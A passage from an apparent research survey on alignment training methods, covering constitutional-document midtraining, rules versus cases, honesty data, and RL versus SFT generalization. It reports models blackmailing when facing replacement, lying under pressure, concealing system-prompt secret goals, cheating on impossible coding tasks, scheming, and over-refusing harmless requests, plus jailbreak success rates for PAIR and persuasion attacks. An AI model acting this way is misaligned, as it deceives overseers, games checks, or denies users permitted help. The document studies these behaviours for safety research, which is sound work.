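Training on a large set of constitutional documents with an emphasis on such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models received only generic chat training afterwards, so the reduction did not come from demonstrations aimed at the problem. In another series of runs, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 of the stories on psychological health to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes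 mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

The remaining 19% is not directly comparable with the 1% that the same team reached with chats about users' dilemmas, because the starting points differ. The team used the chats to further train a finished model that misbehaved 22% of the time on three tests. It used the documents to train a base model, and the 65% covers only blackmail.

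Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the document format mattered. They turned each document into a chat in which a user asked a suitable question and the assistant replied with a lightly reworded version of the text. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, but the advantage was small on open questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts from text that resembles pretraining data, while chats mostly teach it how an assistant talks. A model trained on chats full of unfamiliar claims might learn that the assistant invents things.

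Such comparisons can easily favour documents by accident, because in chat training the model usually learns only from the assistant's words. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents about compassion for animals with questions and answers of similar content. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. Anthropic's conversion avoids most of this problem because the answers contained nearly all of the documents' text.

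### Whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning

To test whether the gains from training on constitutional documents survive reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were also trained on the documents, and two of those were then trained on good demonstrations, either of harmless conduct or of answers about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions trained on documents kept their lead on the alignment tests, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

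Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to reduce misbehaviour, so this training pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a harsher test. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs face a choice and act well. It trained a second copy on documents in which the AIs act badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

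On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the scenarios in the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. On tests with tools, such as impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. In chat, both sets of documents improved behaviour, and on one benchmark the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

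The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, not a constitution for the model being tested. Li and colleagues found that documents achieved little without demonstrations, which OpenAI had deliberately left out. On the blackmail scenario, the one test the two studies roughly share, the OpenAI model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs. Still, a developer can't assume that the effects of several hundred million tokens of encouraging fiction will survive ordinary reasoning training.

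### Rules that no demonstration shows

Document training would be most useful if it taught the parts of a constitution that the demonstrations leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this in their sea-trading world. The documents covered all seven clauses of the fairness charter, but the demonstrations required only five. After fine-tuning, models followed those five clauses with or without document training. For the other two, document training raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

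Many of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the charter. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples for the two undemonstrated clauses with general descriptions of equal length, the gain shrank in both models. This is some of the most direct evidence in favour of cases, because the models learned more about how to apply a rule from text that showed someone applying it than from text that only described it.

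A second experiment used an invented programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning on programs that used four of its rules made models worse at applying four other rules, which they had seen only in documents. The absence of those four from the programs may have taught the models that the rules didn't apply.

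Neither experiment is a fair test of explained values. The charter tells clerks, for instance, to favour the crew with the fewest runs that year and to break ties by the number of days since each crew's last job. Nobody could derive the second instruction from the first, however well they understood the charter's purpose. Models might do better with an omitted rule that follows from a reason they have learned.

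### Reciting a constitution without acting on it

A model can learn what its constitution says without acting on it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. The early models could name the intended traits when asked for important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Training on the final documents improved behaviour on most of the tests, which included a simulated therapy client with delusions and an auditor that applied pressure over five turns. Training on chat demonstrations improved behaviour on all the tests.

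Getting the documents to work took the team many weeks, and several early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. The best source document explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects this mattered but did not test it separately. A short list of traits had produced documents that forced each trait into situations where it didn't belong. A similar fault in the chat data taught one model to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Every example was reasonable, but none included a request that was already clear.

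Baines and colleagues found a gap between knowledge and action within single answers. They trained a Gemma model on documents about the charter, then used reinforcement learning on assignments where the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two conflicted, the model often used the charter in its reasoning traces to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them.

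Anthropic's evidence is more encouraging. Across many experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This correlation rules out a model that only recites the constitution, but it doesn't show that better recall causes better conduct, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately.

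Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think. They conclude that the model does not fully identify with the character described in the documents. The gap remained after training on good demonstrations, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. A developer who asks only about the named assistant may therefore find out only what the model has learned about a character. The developer needs to ask the question both ways and then test the model's behavior.

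### Cases against detailed codes

Jin and colleagues ran the main experiment on cases, using them in reasoning rather than in documents. They compared a detailed safety code with a short instruction to respect social norms and the law, accompanied by a few example cases. The code followed the style of OpenAI's Model Spec, with objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines for 12 kinds of harm.

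They first put this guidance in the prompt, with no further training, and told the models to reason about it before answering. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Model | Attack | No guidance | Detailed code | Short code with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | PAIR | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Persuasion | 19% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | PAIR | 34% | 59% | 55% |
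| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Persuasion | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84% | 56% | 48% |
| Deepthought-8B | Persuasion | 49% | 27% | 20% |

The cases did better than the detailed code in every row, but guidance of either kind helped only Deepthought, the reasoning model. The Llama models usually resisted the attacks better without guidance, perhaps because reasoning about a disguised request gave them more chances to conclude that they should comply. The detailed code also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think it drew the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about cutting jobs at a company, and away from kinds of harm that the code did not list.

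They then fine-tuned two of the models on answers to 500 harmful requests and tested them without guidance in the prompt. The last column shows their full method, which replaces supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It penalises compliance with a harmful request, rewards a refusal with reasoning, and neither rewards nor penalises a bare refusal.

| Model | Attack | Before | Plain refusals | Detailed code | Cases | Cases, with RL |
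|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | PAIR | 44% | 37% | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Persuasion | 19% | 9% | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84% | 51% | 80% | 79% | 76% |
| Deepthought-8B | Persuasion | 49% | 6% | 40% | 31% | 23% |

Training on cases again beat training on the detailed code, though by only one point for Deepthought under PAIR. But training on plain refusals protected against the attacks better than supervised training on cases in three of the four rows. For Deepthought, it beat even the full method by a wide margin.

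Training on plain refusals made the models refuse more harmless requests, as it usually does. With the full method, Llama went from answering 88.0% of the harmless XSTest questions to 89.1%, and Deepthought went from 88.8% to 91.2%. Supervised training on cases had lowered both rates by two or three points. A developer choosing a method for Deepthought would pick plain refusals if only the attacks mattered, but would probably pick the full method if harmless requests mattered too, even though PAIR still succeeded three times in four.

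The version with cases also had much shorter and vaguer rules than the detailed code, so the improvement could come from the cases, the change in rules or both. Its training data included some bare refusals, which may have made the model more resistant. Jin and colleagues also did not run the reinforcement learning with the detailed code. The reinforcement learning rewarded any refusal with reasoning, whatever the reasoning contained, so the last column can't show how much the cases contributed.

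### Why these studies do not rank the options

No experiment has compared rules, cases and explained values under the same conditions. Each study varied a different part of the guidance and tested a different kind of behavior.

| Study | What it compared | What it left open | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues | General and trait-specific principles | Cases and explanations | Which answers a scoring model preferred |
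| Li and colleagues | Bare rules, rules with subrules, rules with reasons | Values without rules, and cases | Agents facing replacement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitutional documents and stories against none | Other kinds of constitution | Blackmail and other honeypots |
| Baines and colleagues | Descriptions of rules with and without worked examples | Rules that follow from a reason | Choices in a simple fictional office |
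| Jin and colleagues | A detailed code against a short one with cases | Cases added to the same code | Jailbreaks and harmless requests |

The options also overlap in practice. The stories about well-behaved AIs are cases that include the reasons for the behavior. The documents in model spec midtraining include case studies, and the short code that Jin and colleagues combined with cases is a general principle much like the one Kundu and colleagues used. A success with any of these mixtures could therefore be evidence for more than one option.

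Two of the results seem to conflict. Adding detail as subrules helped, but in the experiments with cases, more detail did worse than a short code. The models received the detail in different ways. Those trained on subrules learned them from thousands of documents and were tested on only one kind of temptation. Jin and colleagues gave their models the whole code in the prompt, or trained them on reasoning that cited it, and the models had to find the relevant rule while an attacker disguised the request. A long list of rules may be a good source for training documents but hard for a small model to search through as it answers.

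## Honesty data and whether it transfers

An honest answer to a factual question depends on what the particular model being trained has learned, whereas a developer can write a good refusal of a request for bomb instructions without knowing anything about the model. Suppose the training data includes a question about which field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in. Model A outputs "physics" every time, however the user words the question. Model B outputs "music" on one try, "law" on the next and "physics" on a third.

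| Demonstration | What it teaches model A | What it teaches model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Physics." | To state what it knows | To invent an answer when it doesn't know |
| "I don't know." | To deny what it knows | To admit ignorance |

The same demonstration can teach one model honesty and another a bad habit, depending on which facts each has already learned. This makes honesty data harder to reuse than refusals. If a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, some will contain facts the student hasn't learned, and training on those answers teaches it to make things up. The developer has to test the student first and choose training answers based on what it can already answer correctly.

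### Four kinds of honesty

People use "honesty" for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

| Property | Meaning | A test that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's answers are correct | MASK, accuracy score |
| Calibration | Answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time | Expected calibration error |
| Admitting ignorance | The model declines when it doesn't know | AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate |
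| Not asserting what it believes false | The model doesn't contradict its own belief to mislead someone | MASK, honesty score |

If model B always answered "music", its answer would be inaccurate but not a lie. A model that always guessed, and gave the correct probability that each guess was right, would be well calibrated even though it never declined to answer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from errors. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is correct.

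Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model can improve its score by saying less. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, one of which is a request to write disinformation. Ordinary refusal training could handle such requests.

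The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures a different property: how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. A model with a rate near zero could still lie about things it knows.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to fit the training data to the model's knowledge. The researchers had the model answer every training question and compared its answers with the correct ones. They added "I am sure" to the demonstrations for questions it had got right and "I am unsure" to the others. In a simpler variant, they replaced the answers to the questions the model had got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known".

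Zhang and colleagues then tried questions that have no valid answer, such as the lifespan of an invented animal. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with the simpler variant declined to answer more than 97% of the questions in each of three such sets. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, the same model declined only 18% to 35%. They concluded that declining is a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks.

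A model that declined every question would also have scored perfectly on those three sets. The results on answerable questions show that this is a real concern. The table covers the same 7B model and the simpler variant. The fourth column is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those answered.

| Test questions | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct, of all questions | Correct before fine-tuning |
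|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (facts), training domains | 44% | 86% | 38% | 38% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 28% | 70% | 20% | 34% |
| MMLU (multiple choice), training subjects | 10% | 46% | 4% | 27% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 13% | 56% | 7% | 31% |

In the ParaRel domains it had trained on, the model gave as many correct answers as before and far fewer wrong ones. In new domains, it also declined many questions it had previously answered correctly. Some of those earlier correct answers on MMLU were probably lucky guesses, since picking one of four options at random is right 25% of the time, but the model's tendency to decline still transferred better than its ability to judge when to decline.

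Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation for what a model says when it doesn't know. During fine-tuning, the model has no good way to predict the answers to questions outside its knowledge. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like, and it falls back on this blind guess when it meets other unfamiliar questions:

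$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training answer to unfamiliar question $i$, $L$ is the loss, and $P$ is a single distribution of answers that the model uses for all of these questions.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. They also trained the model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar ones, and it declined to answer more often the less it knew. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, how often the model declined no longer depended on what it knew. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't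 show whether the effect carries over to new tasks.

Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the price of a wrong guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, a guess earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

In training, one model earned 0 points for declining to answer, so guessing raised its expected score only when it had more than a 60% chance of being right. Another model earned −3 for declining, so a guess could never score lower than declining. On unfamiliar questions, the first model mostly declined and the second mostly guessed.

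For long answers, a developer usually needs a reward model to judge the facts, but the reward model can lack the relevant knowledge too. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers scored unfamiliar claims far too high. They trained another on answers from the same base model, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, and it learned to give such claims lower scores. With this second reward model, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with the first and 47% with supervised fine-tuning alone.

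A model can also lose the habit of admitting ignorance. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset sharply reduced such admissions, and that about 60 training steps on data like that of R-Tuning restored them. The quick recovery suggests that the model could still distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. I wouldn't rely on speed alone, though, because a model can also learn a few stock phrases quickly, as the research on refusals showed.

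### How often leading models guess

In late 2026, leading models still differed widely in how often they guessed. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

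Better honesty data at Google is only one possible explanation for these results. In the reward experiment above, changing only the score for declining produced one model that guessed and one that declined, even though both trained on the same questions. Reinforcement learning on broadly beneficial traits can also improve honesty. The commercial models differ in pretraining and size, and the firm ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

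Each model's hallucination rate also covers a different set of questions, because it includes only those the model did not answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses on half of the rest. The first has the higher hallucination rate, but it gives wrong answers to about 18% of all questions, compared with 30% for the second.

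### From one kind of dishonesty to another

A model that has learned to admit ignorance may still lie about what it knows. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether training a model to admit small errors also makes it admit a hidden goal. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short chats. In each chat, the assistant answered a school-level question, and when the user asked whether the answer was correct, it told the truth. Half of the answers were wrong.

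The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and a system prompt that told it to keep this goal confidential. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having such a goal when asked directly. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without a secret goal. Over several questions, it revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The training did not change how often it pursued the secret goals.

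Two variations help explain the transfer. In the first, the researchers trained only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as context, and the model then revealed no details of the goals. GPT-4.1 had already judged its answers correctly 99% of the time in this setting, so the admissions had almost no dishonesty to correct. In the second, training it to give wrong answers without the admissions lowered that figure to 72%. The wrong answers in the full training data therefore produced some of the dishonesty that the admissions corrected.

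The second variation used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently answered wrongly. Most of the transfer disappeared when the training data correctly labelled those answers as false, but much of it returned when the data labelled them as true, as the model apparently believed. This suggests that a factually correct demonstration can be a poor way to teach honesty if it contradicts what the model believes.

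One weakness is that the model had to disobey its system prompt to confess, and fine-tuning had made it less obedient in general. When system and user instructions conflicted, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this was the main reason it confessed. Another weakness is that the secret goals came from the prompt. A model might find it harder to report a goal it acquired in training.

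Some models can't report on themselves reliably even when they have no secret to hide. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B chat model confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of their yes-or-no questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. A test of confessions therefore needs a control model with no secret, as in the GPT-4.1 experiment.

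Broader honesty data has also transferred. According to a summary of Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, generic honesty fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings in which models said things they believed to be false. But researchers often create such settings by training a model to lie, and Cooney and colleagues showed that many of the resulting models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model that has absorbed a false fact is mistaken rather than lying, and correcting it is a different problem from making a model honest.

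*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoided this difficulty by using two Qwen3 models whose developer had trained them to censor political topics. The models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answered correctly, so they had the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples, about unrelated topics, of an assistant staying honest when the system prompt encouraged deception or confessing to an earlier deception. This fine-tuning was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers to 90 questions about censored topics, though no method they tried eliminated false answers.

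Another experiment on the same 90 questions shows why such a result needs a control. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B reason about whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, then trained copies of the model on its own reasoning, with either correct or incorrect conclusions. Four of these copies repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether their training answers were true or false. Further training of almost any kind might therefore make a censored model look more honest. Casademunt and colleagues used different data, so we don't know how much of their gain came from this effect, but training a matched copy on dishonest answers would help to find out.

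Africa and Pfau tested whether dishonesty spreads and found that it mostly didn't. They also trained the model on 34 persuasive wrong answers, chosen from cases where it seemed to know better. In 74% of these cases, a simple classifier could recover the author's gender from the model's internal activations. This training somewhat increased the model's use of official framing but did not change its lying on MASK. The experiment covered only one kind of falsehood, with nothing at stake for the model, so it is weak evidence about deception in general.

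Research on lie detection also suggests that dishonesty comes in several kinds. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Those trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Detecting lies is a different task from telling the truth, but a developer would be unwise to assume that training data about factual errors also teaches a model not to flatter.

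### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

A model that says "I can't help with that" may lack the answer or may be withholding it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026) examines whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, one that taught the models to decline questions beyond their knowledge and one that taught them to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

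| Training | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Trivia, correct | Trivia, wrong | Trivia, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% |

Training Llama to admit ignorance made it refuse more than twice as large a share of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Safety training made it decline more trivia questions without reducing its wrong answers, so it was mainly declining questions it would have answered correctly. The side effects varied by model. Safety training also reduced Qwen's wrong answers, and training Gemma to admit ignorance made it refuse fewer harmless questions.

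The order of training mattered in all three models. They refused 66% to 84% of the harmless questions when knowledge training came last, against 15% to 32% when safety training came last. They also refused more of the plain harmful requests with knowledge last (92% to 95%, against 64% to 73%), so they seem to have become more likely to refuse anything. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answers when it comes first. The safety data taught the models to answer harmless requests, and I think a simpler and at least equally likely explanation is that later knowledge training undid that lesson. When the researchers shuffled the two datasets together, the models refused only 16% to 36% of the harmless questions, but they answered fewer trivia questions correctly than with safety last.

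To look for a common mechanism, the researchers wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. One prompt in each set asked about something that doesn't exist, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another made a comparable request about a real, sensitive target. The other two were versions the model could properly answer. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in internal activations between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. The two average differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction.

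A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge prompts, where chance is 50%, but one trained on the knowledge prompts was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety prompts. The two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers, where safety refusals became associated with words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for it.

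A partly shared mechanism would explain why each kind of training spilled over into the other. But the prompts may exaggerate the overlap. A model might decline to look up a fictional person's phone number on privacy grounds, just as GPT-4 refused questions about fictional characters' private details in XSTest. The researchers also kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended, which excluded borderline cases. Repeating the analysis with ordinary trivia that the model doesn't know would give a clearer measure of the overlap. A developer who adds either kind of refusal should retest the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and on factual questions that it used to answer correctly.

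## Reinforcement learning and how far one trained value spreads

When Son and colleagues trained Llama to admit ignorance, it also began to refuse harmless requests more often. Developers usually hope instead that training on a few kinds of good conduct will improve many others. How far the effects of training spread may depend on the method as well as the data, and a common view is that reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

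For a prompt $x$ with the demonstration $y^*$, SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y^*\mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Every word counts, including a stock apology that has nothing to do with the reason for refusing. RL uses only the scores of the model's own answers. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score $r_i$ with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt:

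$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for the first and about −0.6 for each of the others. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

RL might generalize better because differently worded answers can earn the same score, so the model isn't trained to prefer one phrasing. The model also learns from text it was already likely to write, which should change it less. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did.

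But RL can only reinforce behaviour the model already shows sometimes, and it reinforces cheating too if cheating scores well. It also doesn't determine which of several rules a model learns. In the sea-trading experiment, RL on assignments where the charter and the price favoured the same crew still produced a clerk that picked the cheapest crew.

### Card games and street directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the common view its slogan in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training, but had to use "left"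 and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows the success rate under the new rule, with navigation scored step by step.

| Task | Starting point | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

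SFT made the model worse under the new rule every time, and RL made it better, though only by about three points in the card game. Neither task involves safety, and a program can check the answers to both, which is rarely possible for honesty or kindness. The RL runs also began with some SFT, which the model needed to produce answers in a stable format.

Lin and colleagues repeated the card game, added a puzzle about pushing boxes, and found a simpler reason why SFT had failed. They told the trained model to answer with numbers instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right", but scored it as if the old words were still correct. It did almost as well as on the original puzzle, so it had kept its skill but was ignoring the new instruction. It had learned to do this because the instruction never changed during training. When they varied the names of the moves across training examples, the SFT model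 handled new names well. Adding reasoning traces helped it with harder puzzles, and training with both matched or beat RL. A safety dataset in which every example has the same system prompt could cause the same kind of failure.

RL and SFT also differ in the amount of data they use. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but RL had learned from eight answers per problem. When SFT was trained on the same total, about 138,000 answers including 98,000 wrong ones, it generalized about as well as RL. With a mixture of answers from two models, it did better.

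These replies don't show that a developer can skip RL, because both relied on RL-trained models. One such model wrote the reasoning traces that Lin and colleagues used, and another wrote 90% of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture. SFT can evidently pass on much of what a model has learned through RL.

There is less evidence on safety itself. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, models trained by RL with example cases resisted attacks better and answered more harmless questions than models trained by SFT with the same kind of guidance. *Beyond SFT* (2025) argues for RL on the grounds that the safety gains from SFT are unreliable. For instance, the STAR-1 examples helped a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 more than a small Granite model, probably because DeepSeek-R1 had written them. RL avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own answers.

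### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training mix

OpenAI has used RL to train good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown). They also chose twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing. A language model combined traits with domains to write difficult conversations, each with criteria for grading the reply. In one example, a user is about to publish a claim about turmeric and Crohn's disease that the assistant made earlier, but can't find the study behind it. A good reply withdraws the claim and says what the evidence does support.

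These conversations made up 5% of the RL training mix, and OpenAI's standard RL data made up the rest. The comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, covering subjects such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and mental health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations, but the paper doesn't name them, so a developer can't tell what the training made worse.

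Two further experiments tested how far the effect spread. When the researchers trained the model without conversations about health and science, it still improved on health evaluations. When they trained it only on conversations about health, it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. Fourteen of the gains and one decline were significant. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, the score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which a habit tied to medical vocabulary would not have produced.

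A control shows that the gains came from the reward and not just from the conversations. The researchers trained another model on the same prompts but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits gained on seven. The two rewards may have differed in more than their values, though, because the trait criteria were specific to each conversation and a general helpfulness score probably gave the model less detailed feedback.

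The significance tests also cover only variation among test questions. Each condition appears to rest on one training run, and repeated runs can differ.

### Refusals and resistance to pressure

The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chats. To see how much of the improvement came from refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues rescored 20 evaluations using only the prompts that neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of the 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

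That average is flattering, because seven of the 20 evaluations tested the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and it varied a great deal:

| Evaluation | Refused, baseline | Refused, trait-trained | Gain without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Compliance with the model spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
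| Deception with images | 8.3% | 15.9% | +0.011 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in the reasoning trace | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

In coding, the model cheated less even though it also refused less often, so that improvement is real. On the scheming and deceptive reasoning tests, the model did no better once refusals were excluded. Refusing can be the right response to some of these prompts, and excluding refusals may remove the cases where training helped most, but the results give little sign that the model's remaining answers became more honest. The breakdown covers only the model trained in all twelve domains, so refusals may also explain some of the health-only model's gains.

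The model might also have learned to behave well when it recognised a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real traffic, which look less like tests, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, well under half the overall figure. This is still evidence of a benefit in ordinary use, and 3.6 points is probably a better estimate of its size than the overall figure.

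Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training with a prompt that told the models to give misleading medical guidance. On five health evaluations, the baseline's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that asked for careful medical guidance helped both models equally, so the training had not just made the model ignore prompts about medical guidance.

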